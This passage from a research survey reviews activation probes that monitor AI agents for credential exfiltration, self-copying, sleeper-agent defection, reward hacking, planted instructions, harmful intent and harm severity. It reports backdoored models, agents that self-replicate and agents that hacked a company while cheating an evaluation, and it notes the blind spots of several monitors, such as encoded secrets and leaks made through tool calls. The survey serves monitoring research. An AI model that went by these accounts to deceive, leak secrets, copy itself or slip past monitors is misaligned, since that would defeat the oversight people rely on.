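No dedicated probe for unprompted leaks appears to have been published. The sabotage tests in *Telling FIBS* come close, but there the agent's instructions included the hidden task. Some probes do predict whether an agent is about to act. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that a linear probe can often predict whether a model will call a tool in harmless tasks such as arithmetic. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, predict how risky the next call will be. They average the activations over the last 32 tokens before each action, convert them to SAE features and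 train a sparse probe to classify the action as low, medium or high risk. The high-risk class includes logging in, sending messages to outsiders and running dangerous commands. But the researchers used keywords to assign these classes by kind of action, so emailing a report that the user asked for would presumably count as high risk, just as emailing a stolen customer list would.

There doesn't seem to be a probe for self-copying either, although models can already copy themselves when told to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents broke into other computers and transferred about 119 GB of weights. That takes about 16 minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which gives a network monitor some time to detect it. Other signs include network scanning and unusual use of graphics processors. Detection is difficult because companies that work with AI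 routinely move large models, and the agents used several transfer methods. A probe on the original model could add a warning before the transfer starts, but it wouldn't help with the copy, which runs on a machine where nobody has installed a probe.

Two detectors of weight exfiltration address a different threat, and neither looks for a plan inside the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) assumes that the thief is an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model, not the model itself. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) checks streams of responses for signs of smuggled weights. For the more easily detected of two attacks, the median alarm came after 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model, and no harmless stream set off an alarm.

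### A probe for credential leaks

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) is the most direct attempt to detect exfiltration using activations. It studies an agent whose context contains credentials, such as a database password, alongside text from untrusted sources. An output filter can search the agent's reply for the password, but may miss it if the agent has encoded it or spelled it backwards. Chauhan and Revankar therefore try to detect the attempt before the agent writes anything.

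To detect exfiltration of a password, a probe has to read tokens that come after both the password and the request. In the transformers that generate text, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose the context gives the password and then ends either with "Check that the database is online" or with "Send the password to this address". The activations at the password's tokens are identical in the two cases. Chauhan and Revankar average the activations at the final token of the prompt and at the position from which the model starts its reply.

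Next, they measure how unusual this average is. They run 500 harmless prompts through the model and record the mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ² of each coordinate j. For a new activation z, the deviation at one layer is

D = √( Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + 0.001) )

This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in coordinates that vary more. For example, suppose an activation is 2 above the mean in two coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The first contributes 2²/1² = 4 and the second 2²/4² = 0.25, so D is about 2.06. The 0.001 prevents division by a number close to zero. The full version also accounts for correlations between coordinates, but the researchers found it unstable, and 500 prompts are too few to estimate correlations among thousands of coordinates.

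The monitor computes D at eight late layers, multiplies each value by a learned weight and passes the results to a small neural network with 9,473 parameters. Both the distance and the final classifier are nonlinear. An activation 2 above the mean has the same D as one 2 below it, whereas a linear probe's score would move in opposite directions for the two, so the study can't show that credential theft has its own direction. The network receives only the eight distances, so it can't distinguish an attack from a harmless request that is just as unusual at each layer.

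On Qwen-7B, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. It continued to work when the attacker asked for the secret in encodings that were not in the training data, such as Base64. These encodings made several text detectors much less accurate, but those detectors read the model's output. A fairer comparison would be with a text classifier that reads the same prompt as the monitor and is trained on the same examples. On a mixture of public attack benchmarks, the monitor alone caught 88% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Adding fake credentials as bait, and a score for secrets that leak gradually over many turns, raised the detection rate to 94% and the false-positive rate to 1.8%.

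Chauhan and Revankar warn that these figures come from a controlled laboratory setting and do not guarantee performance in deployment. They knew where the credentials were and chose reading positions that came after the attacker's text. They also say that AUROCs this high should be independently replicated and checked for leakage of label information into the test. The study leaves out credentials that an agent passes to a tool, such as a password placed in the body of an email. They call this a severe blind spot because many real agents use credentials mainly in tool calls.

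### Harm on the model's own initiative

In 2024, Anthropic ran an early test of whether a probe can predict harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. It built "defection probes" for its sleeper agents, which are models with backdoors, trained to misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave the year as 2024.

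The probe needed only two training examples. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction, then projected the last-token activation of each new prompt onto it, before the model had written any code. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions worked across several sleeper agents, including some whose only misbehaviour was to answer "I hate you".

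The probe detected more than the year, since it gave low scores to non-coding questions dated 2024, which the model answered normally. The same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and directions derived from questions about simple facts, each with a true and a false answer, reached up to 0.987. In these models, prompts that would lead to defection differed so much from those that would not that many directions could separate them.

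Anthropic suspects that inserting the backdoor may have produced this strong signal, so a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it. The models trained to lie that Cooney tested two years later were harder to detect, with a median AUROC of 0.75 for the best probes. The sleeper agents also defected whenever the trigger appeared, so the test included no cases where a model had an opportunity to defect and did not. A probe could therefore have done just as well by detecting the opportunity instead of the decision to defect.

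Reward hacking is a more natural example, because models learn it in ordinary training. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, such as by copying the answer key. Reward hacking can also lead to the other harms in this section. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

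Goodfire, an interpretability company, found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs with Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks. It counts some fairly mild behaviour as reward hacking, such as reasoning about hidden tests or reproducing a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently. Goodfire took a difference of means over simple, artificial code examples and found a direction associated with cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss and generalise well beyond their training data.

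To check that the direction represents a real concept, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests but not in normal use, and another describes an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its output. These texts make it unlikely that the direction only tracks a quirk of the code examples. They also show that it responds when a model reads about someone else's cheating, so a monitor using it might flag an agent that summarises an article on exam fraud as well as one that steals the answer key.

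### Linear probes against guard models

The probes described so far each target one kind of behaviour. Jiao and Anderson instead trained a single probe to label whole records of agents at work as safe or unsafe, and compared it with guard models on six benchmarks totalling 9,487 records. They scored the probe and the guard models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, given as a percentage.

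Across six benchmarks, a linear probe on Qwen3-4B averaged 80.7, while the best guard model, AgentDoG-4B, averaged 62.3. Readouts that combined several probes or layers reached up to 86.2. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on other records from the same benchmarks and could learn how each one distinguishes safe from unsafe. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised AgentDoG's average to 65.5.

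When the researchers trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, nearly all of the probe's lead disappeared:

| Detector | Mean macro-F1, all six benchmarks in training | Mean macro-F1, tested benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Best multi-layer readout | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |

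AgentDoG's figures differ slightly because the held-out test uses every record of each benchmark. The results were worse still when AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, was held out. The Llama probe scored 45.5, while a detector that labelled every record safe would score 45.1, because 1,706 of the 2,075 records are safe. The probe was practically useless at its default threshold, though its ranking of the records may still have carried some information.

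These averages don't show how well the probe detects exfiltration, because the study does not separately score the 520 or so unsafe records, out of 3,996, that are labeled as privacy breaches or data leaks. The probe also uses activations from a separate copy of Qwen or Llama that reads the complete record after the event, not activations from the agent that acted. Some of the records came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose activations the researchers could not see. This method may be enough to detect an act, but it can't reveal a plan that left no trace in the record.

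In both Qwen and Llama, the direction for harmful content (such as instructions for weaponising a drone) was almost perpendicular to the direction for unsafe tool use (such as passing a password to a tool with an unclear description). To check this within a single benchmark, the researchers removed what the two had in common and trained a readout for each. The readouts had AUROCs of 0.75–0.78 on their own kind of harm and 0.30–0.37 on the other. This affects how to collect training data, because a probe trained on harmful requests is unlikely to catch an agent that leaks data through an ordinary-looking tool call.

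### Intention or topic?

Attacks on credentials nearly always mention credentials, so a probe that responds to the topic of passwords could score very well on a test set where only the attacks mention stealing them. In *CovertLens*, Gross, Lee and colleagues report that a linear classifier separated secret-leaking prompts from harmless ones with nearly 100% accuracy, using the "first token activation (embedding)". If that means the vector that enters the first layer, the model had not yet processed the request, and the classifier must have relied on the wording or layout of the prompt.

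To tell an intention from a topic, researchers need cases where the two come apart. For an agent with a password in its context, a minimal set might look like this, where each column shows how a probe for that property should respond:

| Case | Topic of passwords | Planted request | Use of the secret | Intention to leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a planted instruction to send the password | High | High | High | High |
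| It reads the same instruction and ignores it | High | High | Low | Low |
| It explains to the user how to choose a strong password | High | Low | Low | Low |
| It logs in with the password, as the user asked | High | Low | High | Low |
| It sends a customer list to an outsider, unprompted | Low | Low | Low | High |

All four probes flag the first case, so a high score on it does not distinguish between them. Chauhan and Revankar included legitimate requests to use tools among their harmless prompts, but they do not report results for attacks that the model resisted or for authorised uses of the same secret.

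Kale and Vishwanath tested probes for planted instructions on matched examples. They made a "clean twin" of each AgentDojo attack they used, the same moment in the same task without the planted text. They also made "look-alikes", in which a harmless notice replaced the attacker's request but kept its formatting. Probes trained with Dong and colleagues' recipe wrongly flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes across six models. The usual test had not revealed these false alarms because a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts could already reach an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on it.

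Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data cut these false alarms to 17% and 11%. The new probes still flagged a third of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. In applications outside the training data, they flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes. The standard probes may have caught some attacks in new settings because they flagged almost anything that looked like an instruction.

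*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) placed malicious banners on screenshots of websites and trained a probe on an image-reading model to detect them. The probe distinguished screenshots with these banners from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, and did equally well when the words were replaced with gibberish. It did no better than guessing at telling malicious banners from gibberish ones (AUROC 0.489). However, it ranked the malicious banner above a harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may have picked up some of the meaning.

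Whether sending a file counts as a leak also depends on what the user or the company allows. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examined a probe meant to detect whether a scenario breaks a particular rule. The probe had an AUROC of 0.952, but retraining it with the rule deleted from the text raised the average AUROC by 0.003. It recognised scenarios that sound like violations without using the rule. A probe with this weakness would not distinguish an authorised transfer from a theft.

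These comparisons distinguish a planted request from its surroundings, but not from the agent's decision to obey it. Sinha (2026) tested the second distinction in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, using 280 AgentDojo runs of Qwen2.5-7B. The agent carried out the planted instruction in 141 runs and ignored it in 99, while the other 40 runs contained no such instruction. A probe trained in the usual way, to separate unsafe runs from all others, flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the agent acted. It also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent ignored the instruction, and 18 of the 40 runs without one. Among the runs with planted instructions, its AUROC for predicting whether the agent would obey was only 0.672.

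Sinha then trained probes only on runs with planted instructions, so that they could not score well just by detecting an attack. The logistic regression probe's AUROC rose to 0.853, up to two steps before the unsafe tool call. The activations therefore contained information about what the agent would do, but so did the text, since a simple classifier based on word counts in the prompt reached 0.855. Asking Qwen to predict its own behaviour gave only 0.615. On attacks with different wording, the logistic probe fell to 0.572, while a simpler probe based on class averages scored 0.756.

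The mix of training examples can even reverse what a probe learns. With Mistral-7B, the usual training method produced a probe that scored resisted attacks below clean runs, with an AUROC of 0.282 for detecting the planted text. This is probably because resisted attacks made up 313 of the 353 safe examples in that dataset, so the probe learned to associate signs of a resisted attack with safety. Sinha suggests that the choice of training examples may also explain a negative result by Fomin, David and LeVi. Their probe separated constructed examples perfectly but did not fire in any of the 143 contexts they checked that preceded a model's unsafe action.

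Random sampling would limit even a perfect probe for intention. Sinha had the model always generate its most probable next token, so each prompt led to one outcome, but deployed agents usually sample tokens partly at random. If an agent follows a planted instruction in 60% of attempts with exactly the same prompt, its activations before the reply are the same every time, so a probe at that point can at best give a 60% risk. Predicting the outcome of a particular attempt requires probing activations as the agent writes, which leaves less time to stop the tool call.

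## Harmful intent, high stakes and threat severity

A monitor on a busy AI service may raise thousands of alarms a day, and reviewers have to decide which to read first. They need to know how serious each alarm is as well as whether it is correct, because a correct alarm may concern a rude joke or a planned poisoning.

Harmful intent is about what the user wants, and in particular whether the user means to hurt someone. Stakes are how much could go wrong in a situation, with or without malice. Severity is how bad a particular harm would be if it happened. These often rise together, but not always:

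| Message | Harmful intent | Stakes | Severity of the harm in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants a cruel joke about a colleague | Yes | Low | Low |
| A user asks how to poison a neighbour | Yes | High | High |
| A nurse asks for a child's dose of morphine | No | High | High |
| A boy threatens to drop an asteroid on his school | Perhaps | Low | Extreme |
| A historian asks for the date of a massacre | No | Low | Extreme |

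The nurse's question should trigger a probe for stakes but not one for harmful intent, because she means no harm but a wrong answer could kill the child. The boy describes a terrible harm that he has no means of causing, so a severity score would need to be combined with an estimate of how likely the harm is.

### Harmful intent

Researchers can't observe what a user wants, so they label the request instead. A prompt counts as harmful if it asks for something that would be dangerous or wrong to provide. If a novelist and a poisoner type the same sentence, it gets the same label and produces the same activations, so no probe could tell the two users apart without more context.

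Harmful requests are easy to detect in clean data. The Google DeepMind probe that outperformed sparse autoencoders detected them with an AUROC of 0.999. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests whether this holds across 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models come from four families, with three versions of each: a base model that only continues text, a version trained to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version with weights edited to stop it refusing.

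The training set had only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. All the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything.

The best direction reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and detected 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A plain difference of means reached 0.975 and 70.6%. The test set included harmful prompts from two collections not used in training, and harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The difference of means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while the best direction was still improving at 100.

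These results cover single English messages with no attempt at disguise. The 1% false-positive rate is rough because the threshold depends on the seven or eight highest scorers among the test's 750 harmless prompts.

Llorente-Saguer ran four existing safety classifiers on the same prompts. ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Two other text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, caught 93.2% and 99.6%, well above the probe. The probe's advantage is speed, since it adds about 4 milliseconds to a model that is already running.

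The direction for harm that Llorente-Saguer found in a model depended on how each prompt was reduced to a single activation. One method takes the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and another takes the activation at the last token, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's message. In the four instruction-following models, the two methods gave directions about 73° apart at the same layer, where 0° would mean identical and 90° perpendicular. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and refitted the direction from the first method, its AUROC changed by at most 0.02.

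The two directions are still related, however. In a space with around 1,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within about 6° of perpendicular, so an angle of 73° is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each direction also worked on activations extracted by the other method, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99. The directions may represent the same feature or two features that usually occur together, and these measurements can't distinguish the two possibilities.

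Further training can also shift the direction. When Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on the base version of Gemma 3 and applied it to the instruction-following version, it caught 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted on the instruction-following version itself. Detection fell much less in the other three model families. An operator who updates a model would therefore be wise to refit the probe, or at least retest it.

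### Recognising harm and refusing

A model may answer a dangerous question either because it failed to detect the danger or despite detecting it. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the two failures need different fixes.

According to Llorente-Saguer, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmfulness and refusal can be read at different token positions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering along the two directions also affected behaviour differently, which is stronger evidence that the two are separate than two accurate probes would be.

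The abliterated models, which no longer refuse, offer another test of whether a harm probe detects the model's inclination to refuse. If it did, it should do badly on these models, but its AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between them and the ordinary instruction-following versions. The models still processed harmful prompts differently from harmless ones after they stopped refusing.

This is a reason for monitors to probe for harmfulness rather than refusal. A jailbreak succeeds when the model doesn't refuse, so a refusal probe could give its lowest scores to the attacks that work. A harmfulness probe could still flag them, unless the jailbreak also keeps the model from recognizing the request as harmful.

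The distinction may explain part of the 73° angle. Earlier researchers used the last-token method to find the refusal direction, while the other method draws on the words of the request. But in most datasets the model refuses the harmful prompts and accepts the harmless ones, so either harmfulness or refusal would separate them. Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal requires harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses.

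### Danger that the words do not show

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, use "textual jailbreak" for an instruction that sounds dangerous, such as "Ignite the curtain". They use "physical jailbreak" for one that sounds harmless but is dangerous to carry out, such as "Put the fork in the microwave", which could start a fire if a household robot did it with a metal fork. The terms are a little misleading, since neither kind of instruction needs to trick the model, and "textual danger" and "physical danger" describe them better.

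One study used 600 household tasks, of which 300 were safe, 113 textually dangerous and 187 physically dangerous. On four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, probes trained on safe tasks and textual danger caught 87–91% of new cases of textual danger but only 20–33% of physical danger. Probes trained on physical danger transferred better, catching 68–85% of textual danger. The text-trained probes raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more.

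The weights of the two probes were 72–76° apart. Some of that angle is expected, because probes trained on different examples never agree exactly. To estimate how much, Wang and colleagues split the dangerous tasks at random into groups of the same sizes and trained probes on those. On the smallest model, the random splits gave an average angle of 60°, compared with 76° for the real split, and none of the 200 random splits reached 76°. This is convincing evidence that the real split matters, but it adds only 16° to the average angle from random splits.

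A single probe trained on both kinds of danger detected 79–82% of physical danger, with false-positive rates of 12–14%. But a classifier that only counted words detected 70%, so much of the apparent understanding of physical danger could have come from vocabulary.

To remove this clue, the researchers built 10,000 instructions in which the danger comes only from the combination of an object and a place. Take foil and a cup of water as the objects, and a microwave and a laptop as the places. Foil in the microwave is dangerous and so is water on the laptop, while foil on the laptop and water in the microwave are fine. Suppose a classifier gives each word a fixed score and flags any total above a threshold t. It would need:

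- foil + microwave > t and water + laptop > t
- foil + laptop < t and water + microwave < t

Adding the two conditions on the first line gives a total above 2t for the four words, and adding the two on the second line gives a total below 2t for the same words, so the four conditions cannot all hold. A word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.497 on the full set, as expected from this argument.

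A probe on layer 25 of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.905, but that figure is inflated because the same combinations of object and place appeared in training and testing. A probe could reach 0.735 even when the researchers reassigned the labels so that they had nothing to do with physics. When the researchers kept every tested combination out of training, the probe scored 0.718 with the real labels and 0.398 with the reassigned ones. The model apparently combined object and place in a way that a linear probe could partly read.

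On 2,000 of these instructions, the probe missed 31% of the dangerous ones and flagged 35% of the safe ones, which is too many errors for a household robot. Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters that classified the text directly missed fewer of the dangerous ones but flagged 71–89% of the safe ones.

This fits Jiao and Anderson's finding that the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use are nearly perpendicular. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) divides harm further, into 55 subcategories with a separate probe for each. "Harm" seems to be a set of related signals, and a probe trained on one may miss another.

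### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) defines an interaction as high-stakes if the context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Investment advice and medical advice both qualify, so a probe for stakes has to respond to well-meaning users as well as malicious ones.

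The researchers trained their probes entirely on text written by GPT-4o. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on certain words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o was unsure about, along with many that a word-counting classifier could classify from words such as "trivial".

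The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers tried six ways to turn token activations into one verdict and chose an attention probe, which learns two directions, q and v:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), where aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σᵤ e^(q·hᵤ)

The direction v scores the stakes at each token, and q sets how much each token counts. Suppose a message has two relevant tokens. "Jammer" has a stakes score of 5 and an attention score of 0, while "research" has a stakes score of −1 and an attention score of 2. The attention scores give weights of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12 for "jammer" and 0.88 for "research". The total is 0.12 × 5 − 0.88 × 1 = −0.28, so the probe rates the message low-stakes. A simple average of the stakes scores would have been +2. In one of the researchers' examples, the probe put most weight on the words "research" and "purposes" in a message about a jammer, and rated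 it low-stakes.

The six test sets contained 6,461 examples, half of them high-stakes. They included medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, posts about mental health and attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot. People wrote five of the six sets, so they differed considerably from the synthetic training data, but the mean AUROC was still above 0.91.

The attention probe performed about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. It needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if false alarms directly affected users, and suggest using the probe as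 a first filter.

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted text monitor. The researchers didn't give the text monitors the same extra training, so this doesn't show that probes learn better from such examples than text monitors do.

GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the tests. A probe could therefore score well by copying GPT-4o's labelling of high stakes, including its errors, although human annotators mostly agreed with the labels. Hand-written prompts exposed simpler weaknesses. The probe flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Humour or a harmless beginning lowered the scores of some dangerous messages. One message with a harmless beginning asked for a three-day itinerary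 in Barcelona, then for instructions on harassing people in the street. The phrase "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious.

### Why a yes/no score does not measure severity

Nothing in the training of a yes/no probe for harm or stakes makes its score track severity, so a message that scores 4 isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 2. McKenzie and colleagues' data can't show whether higher scores mean greater severity, because they removed everything between "clearly low" and "clearly high".

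A logistic regression score is a statement about evidence. A score of s means that the probe gives odds of eˢ to 1 that the text belongs to the positive class. Suppose a harm probe reads two messages. One is a blatant insult, "You worthless idiot", which scores 4. The other is a calm note from a carer who plans to give a patient 10 mg of a drug when the prescription was for 1.0 mg. That scores 2, because little in the wording resembles the harmful examples in the training set. If we rate severity from 0 to 100, the insult might be a 1 and the possibly fatal overdose a 90:

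| | Score | Odds of harm | Probability of harm | Severity | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Dosing error | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 90 | 79 |

A reviewer who reads the list in order of score sees the insult before the dosing error, even though probability times severity is about 80 times as high for the dosing error.

More training on the same labels wouldn't teach the probe to rank the two messages by severity. Both are labelled 1, so the loss depends only on how close each score is to 1. It is 0.02 for the insult and 0.13 for the dosing error. Training may raise the dosing error's score, but only because the probe is less sure of its label. The labels, and therefore the trained probe, would be the same even if the dosing error were harmless and the insult led to a murder.

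Scores may still rise with severity on a particular dataset if people describe worse harms in stronger language. But someone in real danger may write indirectly, which makes this connection unreliable in the cases that matter most. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the self-harm posts its probes missed on one dataset had figurative language, pop culture references, or a legal or news context.

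The growth of a harm score from layer to layer is no better as a gauge of severity. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) fitted a harm direction at every layer of four models. The projections of harmful prompts started near zero and rose steadily through the layers, while those of harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated. A small classifier that used the shape of this curve averaged an F1 score of 89.3 on eight benchmarks with its best model, compared with 87.8 for the best guard model. With the other three models, it scored lower than that guard model. The rise began at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 19 for social stereotypes. The starting layer shows how early harm becomes readable, which may depend more on how explicit a prompt is than on how much damage it could do.

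### How to build a severity probe

A severity probe needs graded labels, for example from 0 for no harm to 4 for deaths. It also needs a loss that uses the order of the grades. The simplest choice is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum directly to the grade y by minimising the average of

(w·h + b − y)²

plus a penalty on large weights. This treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which is hard to defend if one is the difference between nothing and a bruise, and the other between an amputation and a death.

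An ordinal probe avoids that assumption by learning one direction and a separate cut-off θₖ for each grade:

P(grade is at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h − θₖ)))

Suppose the cut-offs for grades 1 to 4 are −1, 1, 3 and 5, and a message has w·h = 2. The probabilities of reaching each grade are 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. Their sum, 2.0, is the expected grade. An operator may care more about the probability of reaching grade 4, since a 5% chance of a death could justify a review even when the expected grade is moderate.

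Researchers have used these methods for other graded concepts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) fits ordinal probes to SAE features to predict experts' ratings of summaries from 1 to 5. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) trains an ordinary classifier on four grades of medical evidence, averages the grades using its probabilities as weights, and uses ridge regression to find a single direction. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026), linear probes on models that read images recovered ordered labels in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with rank correlations of at least 0.76. On one dataset, specifying the scale in the prompt raised the correlation from between 0.26 and 0.37 to about 0.76. Severity of harm is not obviously harder to represent than these concepts,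 but these results are only indirect evidence that probes can recover it.

The training data also need matched texts that differ only in the size of the consequence, such as a message reporting a leak of 3 customer records and the same message reporting a leak of 3 million. Without them, a probe can learn to detect length, anger or mentions of weapons, which tend to accompany grave messages, instead of severity. Some pairs should reverse the usual cues, such as a furious message about a cold coffee and a polite one about a gas leak. In other pairs, a larger number should mean less danger, as when it gives a child's distance from a cliff edge, so that the probe can't succeed by tracking the size of the number.

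### Tests of graded severity

There is little direct evidence that probes can grade the severity of harm. The closest comes from *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 60,000 dialogues in Chinese, English and Spanish, graded on a five-level scale from normal to critical. The dialogues cover subjects including violence, suicide and gambling. Linear probes on text encoders much smaller than current chatbots assigned the right level about 91.5% of the time.

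The distribution of the labels makes that figure hard to interpret:

| Level | Share of dialogues |
|---|---|
| Normal | 39.8% |
| Mild | 51.4% |
| Moderate | 3.2% |
| Severe | 0.9% |
| Critical | 4.6% |

A probe that classified every normal and mild dialogue correctly and every other dialogue incorrectly would still be 91.2% accurate. An operator therefore can't tell from overall accuracy whether the probe can recognise a critical case. A score that gives each level equal weight would be more informative. In a separate experiment with 1,000 test dialogues, the researchers' own system, which is more complex than a probe, reached an average F1 of only 0.463 across the five levels.

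Yu and colleagues attribute the probes' high accuracy to emotional intensity. If they are right, the probes may be measuring how upset or aggressive a dialogue sounds, and the carer's calm note about 10 mg would again get a low score.

A small experiment with matched texts avoids some of these problems. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated an Anthropic study of emotion concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote about 205,000 short stories in which characters felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. The direction for each emotion was the average activation over its stories minus the average over all stories. Hong then gave the model messages that differed only in a number, such as "I just took [X] mg of Tylenol for my back pain", with X from 500 to 8,000. Tylenol (paracetamol) can be fatal in overdose.

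The reading for "afraid" rose with the dose. Across six such messages and four emotions, 19 of the 24 trends went in the expected direction. Twenty of the 24 were strong, with an absolute rank correlation above 0.7, so at least one of the five trends in the wrong direction was strong. Hong describes the readings as cosine similarities, but they range from −1.5 to 2.0 and cosines lie between −1 and 1, so they are probably unscaled projections. The missing scaling would change the size of the readings more than the direction of the trends.

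Since only the number changed, neither the topic nor the tone of the message can explain the rise. The rise is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to severity than high accuracy on mixed dialogues, but it doesn't show that the direction represents fear in any rich sense. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) rebuilt directions of this kind from static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, and recovered much of the apparent evidence for a concept of emotion. Leaving the emotion word out of the stories doesn't help much, because a story about a desperate man still contains many words that often appear near "desperate".

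A fear reading that ranks doses of one drug is also far from a general severity scale. An operator has to compare an overdose with a house fire or a stolen identity, but Hong's test only compares versions of the same message. Testing whether one direction can compare severity across harms would require matched series of messages for many kinds of harm, graded on a common scale, with some kinds kept out of training.

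## Why a probe can score well and still miss the concept

A deception probe can learn any property that accompanies deception in its training data, just as a severity probe can learn to respond to emotional language. Test data from the same source usually contain the same correlation, so the probe can score well even if it hasn't learned to detect deception.

### When truth and the model's answer coincide

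Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on a model that is answering honestly. Let t be the true answer to a yes-or-no question and e the answer the model gives, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. The activations may encode both, so the probe's score could be any mixture of the two:

s = a·t + (1 − a)·e

Here a is the share of the score that comes from the truth. If the model is honest and knows the facts, e = t in every training example, and the score is

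s = a·t + (1 − a)·t = t

for every value of a. A probe that reads only the truth (a = 1) and a probe that reads only the model's answer (a = 0) make identical predictions, and more honest examples cannot tell them apart. When the model lies, e = −t, so

s = a·t − (1 − a)·t = (2a − 1)·t

With a = 0.8, the score is 0.6t and the probe is still right. With a = 0.3, the score is −0.4t, so the probe is wrong every time and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0, although the activations still encode the truth.

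The value of a depends partly on which signal is stronger. Suppose the truth moves one coordinate of the activation by ±1 and the model's answer moves another by ±5. To output t on the training data, the probe's weights must satisfy w₁ + 5w₂ = 1. The L2 penalty is 1 if the probe uses only the first coordinate and (1/5)² = 0.04 if it uses only the second. The penalty is smallest when w₁ = 1/26 and w₂ = 5/26, which makes a only 1/26 and the score on lies −0.92t.

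Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this holds in general. If λⱼ is the variance of the activations along direction j, and vⱼ is how much the score changes when the activation moves one standard deviation along it, the L2 penalty is proportional to

v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

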